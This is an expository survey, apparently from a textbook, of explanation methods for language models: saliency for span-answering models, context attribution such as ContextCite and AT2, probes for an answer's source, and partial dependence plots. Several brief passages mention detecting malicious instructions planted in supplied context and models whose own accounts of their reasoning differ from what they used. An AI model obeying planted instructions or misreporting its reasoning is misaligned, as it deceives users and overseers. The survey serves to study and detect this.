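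Mihaila trains a small neural network, ExpNet, to interpret attention weights. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer, the weights in both directions between that token and the classification token for each of 12 heads. It learns to predict which words people marked as reasons for a label, though for two of the three datasets the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts and people marked the test texts. Methods for tracing generated answers to source passages also learn how much to rely on each head.

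ExpNet was trained on two tasks and then used to explain a third. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.398 for film reviews, 0.468 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.473 for hate speech. The best of the twelve established methods scored 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396. On the ungrammatical sentences, though, marking words at random scored 0.387, higher than all twelve. ExpNet's 95% interval on that task, 0.389 to 0.547, starts just above the random score, so its advantage over chance is uncertain.

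A more basic limitation is that the scores measure agreement with people. Mihaila defends this choice by arguing that plausibility matters most in high-stakes settings and that deletion tests are unreliable. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge suggests the opposite, because a persuasive but false explanation does the most harm where the stakes are high. ExpNet's training does not reward it for finding a word that BERT relied on but people would not have marked.

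PR-XAI, from Azarkhalili and colleagues, turns the attention matrices into a graph and applies PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. Each token has one node per level of the network, so a text of six tokens in a six-layer model has 6 × 7 = 42 nodes. In the best version, the edges between neighbouring levels carry gradient-weighted attention. A random walker follows the edges, choosing heavier ones more often, and jumps to a new node 15% of the time. A node's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends there.

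In masking tests on five datasets, this version came first on four by small margins and lost narrowly on Yelp reviews. On SST-2 it scored 0.412, compared with 0.405 for AttCAT, 0.401 for integrated gradients and 0.348 for raw attention. Azarkhalili and colleagues also describe a consistent hierarchy in which pure attention trails gradient-based methods, but their IMDb results don't fit it, since rollout, which uses only attention, scored 0.354 and integrated gradients scored 0.350.

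Another test surrounded IMDb reviews with neutral sentences from elsewhere, which shouldn't affect the sentiment. With 100 to 200 tokens added before and after the review, PR-XAI kept 71% of its original top tokens, versus 68% for AttCAT, 67% for a SHAP method and 61% for raw attention.

Much of the score in Azarkhalili and colleagues' method may simply be the sum of the gradient-weighted attention around each token. Their graph gives each edge the same weight in both directions, and on such a graph a walker that never jumps spends time at each node in proportion to the total weight of its edges. They say the walk captures long chains of influence, and comparing the scores with the simple sum would show what PageRank adds. The method also doesn't yet work for models that process text from left to right, including most large language models now in use, because their one-way attention skews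 the scores by position.

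## Explaining question answering models that select a span of text

Saliency methods for classifiers also work on models that answer a question by selecting a span of a passage. The formulas stay the same, but the analyst must choose which of two outputs to explain and which of two texts to blank out. Most of the research dates from 2018 to 2022, before models that write their own answers took over much of this work.

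### Two scores and two texts

A BERT span model processes the question and the passage as one sequence, with a separator token between them. From the final vector at each position, it computes one score for an answer starting there and another for an answer ending there. It adds the start and end scores for every valid pair of positions and returns the span with the highest total. In "The bridge opened in 1932, nine years after work began", the model returns "1932" if its two scores add up to more than those of "nine years" or any other span.

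Each answer therefore has two saliency maps. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) explains only the start score. In its test of occlusion on 100 examples, averaging the start and end maps gave a very similar ranking of tokens. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) explains both scores for BERT on SQuAD, a dataset of about 108,000 questions whose answers are spans of a passage. With ordinary integrated gradients, masking the top half of the tokens gave a comprehensiveness of 0.732 for the start and 0.738 for the end. Using only the start score probably loses little, although similar average comprehensiveness doesn't prove that the two maps highlight the same words.

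The model also applies a softmax across positions, as a classifier does across classes, so a word can raise the probability of "1932" by lowering the start score of "nine". A map of the logit for "1932" doesn't show this effect.

What the scores measure depends on which part of the input the baseline blanks out. If it blanks out the question but keeps the passage, the scores show how the question's words changed the probability of this answer, and the passage gets no scores. If it blanks out both, the scores combine the influence of the question and the passage. Sinha Roy and Kundu never mask the separator, because the model needs it to tell the question from the passage. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, object that masking part of a question often makes it nonsensical, so it is unclear what a good model should do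 with it.

The choice of filler token also matters, because integrated gradients requires a neutral baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that a model's output for a 100-token input was 0.07 when every token was a mask and 1.12 when every token was padding, so the mask was closer to neutral.

### Which question words the answer depends on

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applies integrated gradients to three models, which answer questions about images, tables and passages respectively. The baseline replaces each question word with the padding embedding and keeps the rest of the input unchanged. Only the passage model selects a span, but all three models made little use of words that people would consider essential.

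The image model correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Few of the question's words had high scores, and replacing "symmetrical" with "spherical" left the answer unchanged. Across the dataset, the top-scoring words were mostly generic, such as "what", "how" and "there", while nouns often scored close to zero.

Mudrakarta and colleagues then checked this by changing the questions. When they replaced the subject of each correctly answered question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet" or "childhood", 75.6% of the answers stayed the same. When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its accuracy. With no question at all, it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, so most of what it kept with "color" alone comes from the image.

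In the most convincing check, the scores predicted which meaningless prefixes would do the most harm. The prefix "in not many words", made of generic words that the model relied on, cut accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%. Two similar phrases had about the same effect, and the model answered only 19% of the questions correctly whichever of the three was added. Prefixes made of low-scoring words did much less damage. "Answer this for me", also four words long, left accuracy at 49.8%, and the model answered 46.9% of the questions correctly whichever of three such prefixes was added.

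The table model, Neural Programmer, turns a question into a short program of operations on rows and columns. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the word "gold" triggered an operation that picks the first row. The answer was right only because the table happened to be sorted by medals. On tables with altered contents and row order, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. It fell to 28.5% when the researchers deleted words such as "at" and "the" from the questions. Adding a phrase built from trigger words lowered accuracy to between 10% and 23.5%, depending on the phrase, and the model answered only 3.3% of the questions correctly with every one of the four phrases tested. Phrases without trigger words lowered accuracy only to about 30%.

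The evidence is less direct for the passage model. Mudrakarta and colleagues used 1,000 examples of an existing attack, which adds a misleading sentence to a SQuAD passage. The attack failed in 63% of cases where the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, compared with 40% of the other cases. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", adding that Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco did not fool the model, but changing "Bracco" to "Melfi" did. This fits the idea that the model relies on a few key words, though the two groups of sentences may differ in other ways.

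Feng, Wallace and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different span model in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). They repeatedly deleted the question word with the lowest gradient score, as long as the model still selected the same span. This shortened SQuAD questions to an average of 2.27 words. For example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people were given the shortened questions instead of the originals, their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.58 to 31.72.

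In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the word "Broncos" had the lowest importance score, although the passage describes two teams. Feng and colleagues point out that the score was accurate, because deleting the word barely changed the model's confidence, and that the fault lay with the model. But the maps were also unstable. In another question, deleting a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

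Transformers also have this weakness. Ye and colleagues trained a RoBERTa span model that scored 92.2 F1 on SQuAD but 68.0 on the version with misleading sentences. On two-step questions, their maps sometimes showed the model relying on "what government position" and ignoring the clause that identified whose position it was.

### Layer by layer in BERT

The 2018 research treated each model as a single function. Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, asked what each of BERT's 12 layers contributes. They computed integrated gradients from a zero baseline at every layer, took the L2 norm for each passage word and kept the five highest-scoring words. They then counted how many belonged to the answer, how many also occurred in the question and how many stood within five words of the answer. The table shows these shares, in percent,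 for SQuAD and for DuoRC, whose passages are longer, at about 500 words:

| Layer | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: question words | SQuAD: near answer | DuoRC: answer | DuoRC: question words | DuoRC: near answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 9.5 | 35.1 | 17.9 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 32.4 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 41.2 | 10.6 | 31.1 |
| 10 | 34.3 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 43.9 | 5.6 | 15.9 |
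| 11 | 34.6 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 44.4 | 6.0 | 33.7 |

Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the early layers match the question to the passage, while the later ones focus on the answer and the words around it. The decline in question words is clear on both datasets, but the growing weight on words near the answer is not clear on DuoRC, where their share halved between layers 7 and 10 and then doubled in the last layer.

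The architecture also causes part of the trend towards the answer. The model computes a word's start score from the final vector at that word's position, so attribution has to converge on the answer's positions in the layers near the top of any span model.

For "how many" and "how much" questions in SQuAD, the share of the passage's numbers that ranked among the top five words rose from 5.6% in layer 0 to 17.7% in layer 10. The researchers were puzzled that BERT seemed to focus increasingly on wrong candidates yet answered 87% of these questions exactly right. The competition between positions may explain this. If "eight" is the answer and "four" is its closest rival, changing the vector at "four" can change the probability of "eight". The L2 norm would then mark "four" as important even if the model had correctly rejected it. Signed scores could have tested this explanation.

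Later work has intervened on parts of a model to find which ones the answer depends on. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that generate an answer found in the passage. They replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with outputs from a run on an unrelated question and passage. Replacing about 10 heads made the original answer very unlikely, but they had to replace more than 30 when the model answered from memory. These interventions give stronger evidence about mechanism than a score per layer, and the results suggest that whole layers were too coarse a unit, although these models differ from BERT.

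### Testing for the words a competent reader would use

An obvious test of a span model's saliency map is whether the highest-scoring token lies in the selected answer. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) test a method that passes the output score backward and divides it among the inputs of each operation. They report that the top token was in the answer for 97% of answers from RoBERTa and 99% from Flan-T5. However, a program that just highlighted the selected answer would score 100% on this test without showing why the model chose it.

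Ray Choudhury and colleagues set a harder test by specifying in advance which words a competent reader would need. In "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?", the expected word is "earlier", which should score higher on average than the other question words, excluding the film titles and the verb. Coreference questions require working out that different words refer to the same person. If a passage introduces Barack Obama and continues "He was born in Hawaii", the expected words for "Who was born in Hawaii?" are "Barack Obama" and "He".

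They combined this with a test of behaviour. For comparison questions, they swapped "earlier" for "later" or made a similar change that reversed the answer. For 100 coreference questions, they inserted a sentence that made someone else the correct answer. A saliency map passed if the model had answered both versions correctly and the expected words scored significantly higher than the others. The table gives the percentage that passed, apparently counting only pairs with two correct answers:

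| Model, largest first | Comparison, integrated gradients | Comparison, occlusion | Coreference, integrated gradients | Coreference, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 | 81.8 | 36.4 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

According to occlusion, larger models are more likely to rely on the expected words, but according to integrated gradients, they are less likely to. The coreference columns may be based on very few cases, since BERT-small's scores of 83.3% and 33.3% would match five and two out of six.

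### A weak model or a weak explainer

When a map misses an expected word, either the model ignored the word or the method failed to detect its use. The saliency scores can't distinguish these possibilities, but the model's behaviour sometimes can. The two versions of a comparison question differ only in the comparative, so a model that answers both correctly must be using it. RoBERTa-large scored 98.9 F1 on the reversed questions, yet integrated gradients passed for only a third of its pairs. These failures probably come from the method, at least with a mask baseline and an L2 norm. The significance test may also miss real differences when there is only one expected word, but occlusion passed the same test twice as often.

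Ray Choudhury and colleagues also consider the opposite explanation, that integrated gradients are faithful and a heavy weight on the comparative is a bad sign. BERT-small answered 87% of the questions with "earlier", "first" or "older" exactly right, but only 28% of the others. Those three words are about twice as common in the training data as all the other comparatives combined. Overreliance on familiar words could explain the small models' high attribution scores, but not the low scores for a word that RoBERTa-large must have used.

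For coreference, more of the problem comes from the models. The inserted sentence lowered RoBERTa-large's F1 from 92.0 to 70.7 and BERT-large's from 86.2 to 50.8, so they often failed to follow the changed references.

A model can also rely on the right word without understanding it. When the researchers used comparatives that had not appeared in training, such as "less old", RoBERTa-large's F1 score fell to 77.2. A perfect map of the original question would have highlighted "earlier" without showing that the model had learned particular words more than the general idea of comparison.

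A map can also highlight a word that a person would expect to matter but that the model doesn't need. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a model was asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients highlighted "documentary" in both descriptions, but the model still answered "yes" when the researchers changed either or both words to "romance".

They tested whether maps could predict such behaviour for 50 yes-or-no questions. The best token-level methods were right 72% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. A method that scores pairs of tokens, by applying integrated gradients to the attention weights of one layer at a time, reached 84%. Its advantage nearly disappeared on two-step questions (78% versus 76%, a difference of one example out of 50), even though pairs seem a natural unit for matching a question to a passage. These figures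 are all optimistic because each method used the threshold that gave it the best accuracy on the same examples.

Later evidence from generative models also favours occlusion. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested whether maps show if an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. Occlusion was more informative than integrated gradients or attention, but its results varied widely between models and datasets. Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because the study used only 10 points and a padding baseline.

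## Tracing generated answers to the supplied context

A model that writes its own answer may draw on a passage without copying any of it, so there is no selected span to explain. It may also ignore the passage and answer from what it learned in training. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "context attribution" for finding which parts of a supplied text, if any, led a model to generate a particular statement. A context attribution method scores each source in a list, where a source may be a document, a sentence or a single word.

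### Influence and support

Contributive attribution looks for text that caused a statement, and corroborative attribution looks for text that supports it. The two can give different results. Suppose the context contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932, nine years after work began", and the model wrongly adds the nine years and answers "1941". Nothing in the context supports that answer, but a contributive method should still identify the sentence as its source. If the model instead answers "1932" and had already learned that date in training, the sentence supports the answer but may not have influenced it.

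Citations in generated answers usually concern whether a source supports a claim, not whether it influenced the answer. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), the most common check uses a separate model to judge whether the source implies the claim, which can't show whether the first model used the source. Citations that a model writes alongside its answer don't guarantee that it used the source either. Support may be enough for a reader who only wants to verify a date, but influence matters more to a developer tracing a wrong answer or looking for a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

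### Removing sentences at random

The method in *ContextCite* is close to LIME, with sentences in place of words:

1. Generate a response R from the full context and the question.
2. Make a few dozen copies of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would generate R again. This takes one forward pass per copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences remain.

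The linear model is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i remains and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but the quantity on the left has no such limits, which suits a linear model better. For a long response p is tiny, and the quantity is almost the same as the log-probability.

In one example, the context had 98 sentences and the method used only 32 copies. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so the method adds a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was often the case in summarisation and question answering.

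Random removal also handles repeated information better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose two sentences both give the date, and log(p / (1 − p)) is 2 if at least one of them remains and −2 if neither does. Removing them one at a time gives both a score of zero. Occlusion has the same weakness with "a great, great film". A linear fit to all four combinations of keeping and removing the two sentences, without the penalty, gives each a weight of 2.

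The method explains one sentence of a response using the probability of that sentence given the context and everything the model has already written. This can hide the passage's influence. If the model's first sentence says that the bridge opened in 1932 and a later sentence repeats the date, the model can copy the date from the first sentence, and the passage may get little credit for the repetition.

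### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

The top-k drop measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed:

top-k drop = log p(R | full context) − log p(R | context without the top k)

If removing one sentence lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the top-1 drop is log 8, or about 2.1. This metric is essentially comprehensiveness computed with log-probabilities.

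The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores instead of only the highest. Computing it involves removing many random sets of sources and, for each removal, adding up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response, so a value of 1 means that the scores rank every removal correctly. In the example with the repeated date, the LDS over the four combinations is 0.82. It is below 1 because the scores predict a more probable response with both sentences than with one, but the actual probability is the same.

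With 32 ablations, ContextCite consistently matched or beat attention, gradient norms, text similarity and leave-one-out scores on these measures. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In a more practical test, ContextCite gave the highest score to a planted malicious instruction more than 95% of the time. These instructions were meant to control the response, so they are probably easier to find than sentences that influence it subtly.

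### AT2: learning which attention heads to use

Running 32 or more forward passes for every explanation is expensive. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, proposed AT2, which does the ablations once, in advance, and uses them to learn which attention heads are informative. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ · aₗₕ(s)

where the sum runs over all heads. Here aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to s, added up over the tokens of s and averaged over the tokens of the generated statement. Each head has one coefficient θₗₕ, which stays the same for every text.

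Fitting the coefficients takes these steps:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and generate a response to each.
2. For each response, mask a random half of the source tokens, on average, and record the probability of the response. Repeat this 32 times, for about 64,000 forward passes in total.
3. Start with equal coefficients, which amounts to averaging the heads.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the unmasked tokens correlate as strongly as possible with log(p / (1 − p)).

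To explain a new response, the software only has to multiply each head's attention weights by that head's learned coefficient and add the results. Suppose one head gives 0.6 to the sentence with the answer and 0.1 to an irrelevant one, while another head gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the two heads ranks the irrelevant sentence first, by 0.40 to 0.35. With learned coefficients of 1 and 0.1, the sentence with the answer ranks first, by 0.61 to 0.17.

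Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of summaries and questions, measuring performance by the top-5 drop and the LDS. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradient norms on both models. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

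Each AT2 explanation takes less than half as long as one forward pass and less than an eighth as long as one backward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. AT2 also needs 64,000 initial passes, so it takes less total computation than a method using 32 ablations per explanation only after about 2,000 explanations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to shorten prompts from HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages and most of the others are distractors. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. On 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention or by 32 ablations per question. The result shows that AT2 is useful, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because keeping relevant passages should help even if the model hadn't used them the first time.

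AT2 also has limits that more training data wouldn't remove. Its scores add up over tokens, so they can't capture the effect of two sentences that matter only in combination. Attention also affects the probabilities of all the words the model might produce, not just the one it does. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and AT2 may credit the evidence for "dog" when explaining "cat".

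Both methods need probabilities, and AT2 also needs attention weights, but many commercial models return only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains a separate network to tell a model's real prompt–response pairs from mismatched ones. Another small network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen part of the response. The paper describes this as observational attribution, not causal modelling. A sentence that fits the response well could get a high score without having influenced it, so the score is closer to a measure of support.

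### Answers with a known source

The top-k drop and the LDS both define influence as the effect of removing text. Sun and colleagues instead used questions whose answers reveal their source. For example, a model asked where Newport County A.F.C. has its headquarters answers "Newport" from memory. They then supplied a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. The model used the passage if it answered "Ankara" and its memory if it answered "Newport".

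They tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, in four set-ups:

- **Conflicting:** one passage contradicts the model's memory.
- **Irrelevant:** one passage is about something else but contains a tempting wrong answer.
- **Double-conflicting:** two passages contradict both the model's memory and each other.
- **Mixed:** one passage is irrelevant and the other contradicts the model's memory.

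The main question was how much the five highest scores in the context reveal about the answer's source. Sun and colleagues measured this by the share of uncertainty that the scores remove, where 0% means they are useless and 100% means they always identify the source. They also recorded how high the copied answer word ranked, as 1 divided by its position in the list. These are the results for the conflicting set-up:

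| Method | Uncertainty about the source removed | Reciprocal rank of the answer word |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation of single tokens | about 19.8% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | about 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Single-head attention | about 9% | 0.147 |

Ablation reached its figure in only half of the combinations of model and dataset. Integrated gradients left about 91% of the uncertainty but were good at locating the answer word. When the model had copied that word, they typically ranked it about third. A map can therefore highlight "Ankara" correctly and still be a poor indicator of whether the model relied on the passage.

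Sun and colleagues' method, MechLight, computes how much each attention head directly raises the logit of one candidate answer relative to the other. It selects the head that most favours the answer the model gave and displays that head's attention weights. The user must therefore know both candidate answers in advance, and someone with an ordinary question usually won't. MechLight also selects heads differently for answers from the passage and answers from memory, which may make the two cases easier to tell apart. With two passages, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, compared with 17.9% for ablation.

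All the methods lost accuracy on longer contexts. Passages in the Fakepedia dataset had an average length of about 700, compared with 38 in World Capital. The unit appears to be characters, since the typical World Capital passage "The capital of Afghanistan is Valletta" has exactly 38. A passage of 700 characters is only a paragraph, so these results are weak evidence about how the methods would perform on documents of many pages, though they give no reason to expect better accuracy there.

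When there were two long passages, ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, closer to the question, while single-head attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages didn't remove these position biases. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may use text differently depending on its position, but that the methods may also distort the result. The methods must account for at least part of the bias, because they erred in opposite directions on the same model and text.

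### Why good deletion scores did not help

Sun and colleagues also ran deletion tests, which did little to reveal the failures. In the conflicting set-up, single-head attention had the highest comprehensiveness for Qwen2.5-7B on both datasets they reported. Integrated gradients came within 4% of ablation, or beat it, on both models.

A deletion test examines one text at a time and uses only the order of the scores. Deleting the top-scoring words should hurt the answer when the model takes "Ankara" from the passage, but it may also hurt the answer when the model recalls "Newport" from memory, because those words include the name of the club. A method can therefore pass in both cases even if its five highest scores look much the same in each. The known-source test compares scores between texts, so a method passes only if its scores differ when the source differs. Sun and colleagues also rescale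 the scores for ablation and integrated gradients so that their absolute values add up to one. This discards the overall size of the effect, which might have helped to distinguish the cases.

AT2's success is consistent with these results. Its coefficients are fitted to predict the effects of ablation, and the top-k drop and LDS measure how accurate those predictions are within each text. The attention method that failed in the known-source test uses one head from the last layer, whereas AT2 combines all heads and learns a weight for each. MechLight's better results also suggest that the choice of head matters a lot. But Sun and colleagues didn't test AT2, so it is unclear whether its scores can be used to distinguish answers based on the passage from answers based on memory.

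Later work adds to the doubts about relying on removal alone. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents. They asked multiple-choice questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. The passage rankings from ContextCite and three other methods changed considerably after fine-tuning, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores tended to fall after fine-tuning for the three methods that use the response's log-probability.

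None of the four methods could identify which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful when a model has already learned a passage's contents. That seems too strong for contributive attribution, where a passage should get a low score if the model could answer without it. Their labels also record where each passage came from, not whether the model retained its contents. Still, the methods have a practical problem, because a low score may mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

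They also found that the best method depends on the measure. On ordinary question answering and summarisation, ContextCite had the highest LDS for every model and dataset in their main comparison. On the cybersecurity questions, they measured how accurately the unmodified model answered using only the top passages, and how much accuracy it lost without them. Another method, TracLLM, came first in seven of these nine comparisons. For the largest model, TracLLM's top passage alone recovered 86% of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing it lost only 25%, evidently because other passages contained much of the same information.

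### Reading the source from the model's internal state

A model's internal vectors reveal more about the source of an answer than these highlights do. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on the vectors of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict whether an answer came from the passage or the model's memory. The answers were either names that the model could recall without help and that had been removed from the passage, or names that it couldn't recall but could read there. Each answer therefore had only one possible source, and no passage had to contradict the model's memory. The classifiers reached F1 scores of up to 0.96.

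Some of this may come from the wording of the passages, since classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67. The score fell to 0.72 in a harder test, where the passages contained the right answer in an unrelated context. Even so, the results suggest that the model contains information about the source and that most highlights fail to show it. The classifier can't point to a sentence, but it could be used to check whether an answer came from the context before an attribution method locates the source sentence. Brink and colleagues didn't test that combination.

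Brink and colleagues also criticise tests based on conflicting passages, because these tests mix the question of where an answer came from with that of how a model resolves a contradiction. The criticism applies to the evaluation by Sun and colleagues, who accept that they have no known answers for passages that agree with the model's memory. Such passages are probably the most common kind in practice.

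### Attribution through intermediate reasoning

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and AT2 can treat the sentences of that reasoning as sources. On DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, it again performed about as well as running many ablations for each example. But AT2 doesn't trace influential reasoning back to the prompt.

CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follows the influence all the way back. It applies an existing attribution method to every generated sentence, treating both the prompt and the earlier generated sentences as sources. It replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so that each generated sentence's incoming scores add up to one. The result is a matrix A, in which each row shows what one sentence drew on directly. The total influence over all routes is

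Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a finite number of terms, because influence can only pass from earlier text to later text.

Suppose a first line of reasoning draws 0.9 from prompt sentence P1 and 0.1 from P2, and the answer draws 0.8 from that line and 0.2 directly from P2. CAGE adds up every route, so the total is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for P1 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 for P2. Simpler methods that count only direct influence from the prompt would give all the credit to P2. FlashTrace addresses the same problem with a limited number of hops.

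Besides its deletion tests, the paper checks whether maps cover the sentences needed to solve short arithmetic problems. Each problem also contains added irrelevant sentences. A needed sentence counts as covered if its share of the attribution is between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average improvement across all 20 was 40%. For Llama 3 8B with a simple removal method, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44, so most needed sentences still got too much or too little attribution. The test assumes that the model used every sentence a person would need.

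CAGE's rescaling makes the graph stable, but it also prevents the graph from showing that an answer came from memory. Every generated sentence must distribute its full weight over earlier text, so the shares assigned to parts of the prompt always add up to 100%. If a model ignored the passage about the bridge and recalled "1932" from training, CAGE would still divide all the credit among parts of the prompt. Like FlashTrace, CAGE can't show which sentences counted against the answer. The paper presents the graph as a simplified model of influence, not a description of the network's internal computation.

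Testing every influence directly would avoid these assumptions, but the number of tests grows with the square of the text's length. For 1,000 words of reasoning, comparing each word with all those before it takes about half a million tests. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) uses fewer tests by removing one prompt word at a time and measuring the change in the log-probability of the entire response. This doesn't show which step of the reasoning a word affected.

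The paper uses these removals to check models' accounts of their own reasoning. It looks for words whose removal changes the generated text even though, by the model's own account, its prediction would stay the same. Such words are a reason to keep measuring what a model used instead of relying on its account.

Training may make those accounts more accurate. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to state which supplied information influenced them. Among answers that matched a suggestion in the prompt, a classifier given only the question and the suggestion ranked an influenced answer above an uninfluenced one 78% of the time. Adding the model's statement raised this to 87%. With reworded prompts, Qwen3-8B improved much more on tool output, which the training had covered, than on metadata fields, which it had not. The paper claims only that the statements are more accurate, not that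 the model can observe its own computation.

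## Partial dependence plots

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced PD plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one chosen feature. For a model f and a value x of that feature,

PD(x) = E[f(x, X_rest)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, rest of row i)

where X_rest stands for all the other features. The average covers all n rows, whatever value of the chosen feature they really had. Drawing the curve for income in the credit model takes four steps:

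1. Pick a value, such as €20,000.
2. Write it into the income column of every row and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on all the altered rows and average the predictions.
4. Repeat for the next value, then join the points.

With 20 income values and 10,000 applicants, this takes 200,000 predictions. Using a random sample of the applicants requires fewer predictions but adds sampling error. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variance of this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of applicants sampled.

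Friedman also gave a shortcut for decision trees that doesn't need the data. At a split on income, the software follows the branch that matches the chosen value. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training rows that took it. Those fractions describe only the rows that reached the split, so the shortcut can give a different curve from the four steps above when features are correlated. Suppose half of all applicants have a high debt ratio, but 80% of those with low incomes do. If the tree splits on income first, the shortcut gives the high-debt branch a weight of 0.8 at low incomes, while the four steps give it 0.5.

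### Reading the vertical axis

The vertical axis shows an average prediction in the model's own units. For a classifier, this may be a probability or a raw score, according to *Partial dependence plots* in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) includes a curve for ST depression, a measurement from an electrocardiogram, in a model of heart disease. The curve climbs steeply above 2 mm and levels off at about 0.7 above 3 mm, so the average predicted risk would be about 0.7 if every patient had a reading above 3 mm. The average prediction for patients who actually have such readings may be different, because they probably differ from other patients in other ways too.

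Some plots subtract the mean, so that zero stands for the average prediction. Panels for different features may use different vertical scales, as Friedman's do, so a steep line in one panel can represent a smaller effect than a shallow line in another. Friedman marked every tenth percentile of the feature on the horizontal axis, which helps readers see where the data are sparse.

### When opposite effects cancel

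Suppose a model's output is x₁ when x₂ is positive and −x₁ otherwise, and both cases are equally common. With x₁ set to 1, half the rows get a prediction of 1 and half get −1, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 at every other value of x₁, so the PD curve is flat even though x₁ affects every prediction.

Friedman wrote that PD describes a feature's effect completely if the model adds that effect to the effect of the other features or multiplies the two. This example is an exception to the multiplicative case because the output is x₁ multiplied by either +1 or −1, and the multiplier averages zero. Friedman also suggested drawing the curve for a few randomly chosen rows and comparing each curve with the average, which would catch the problem.

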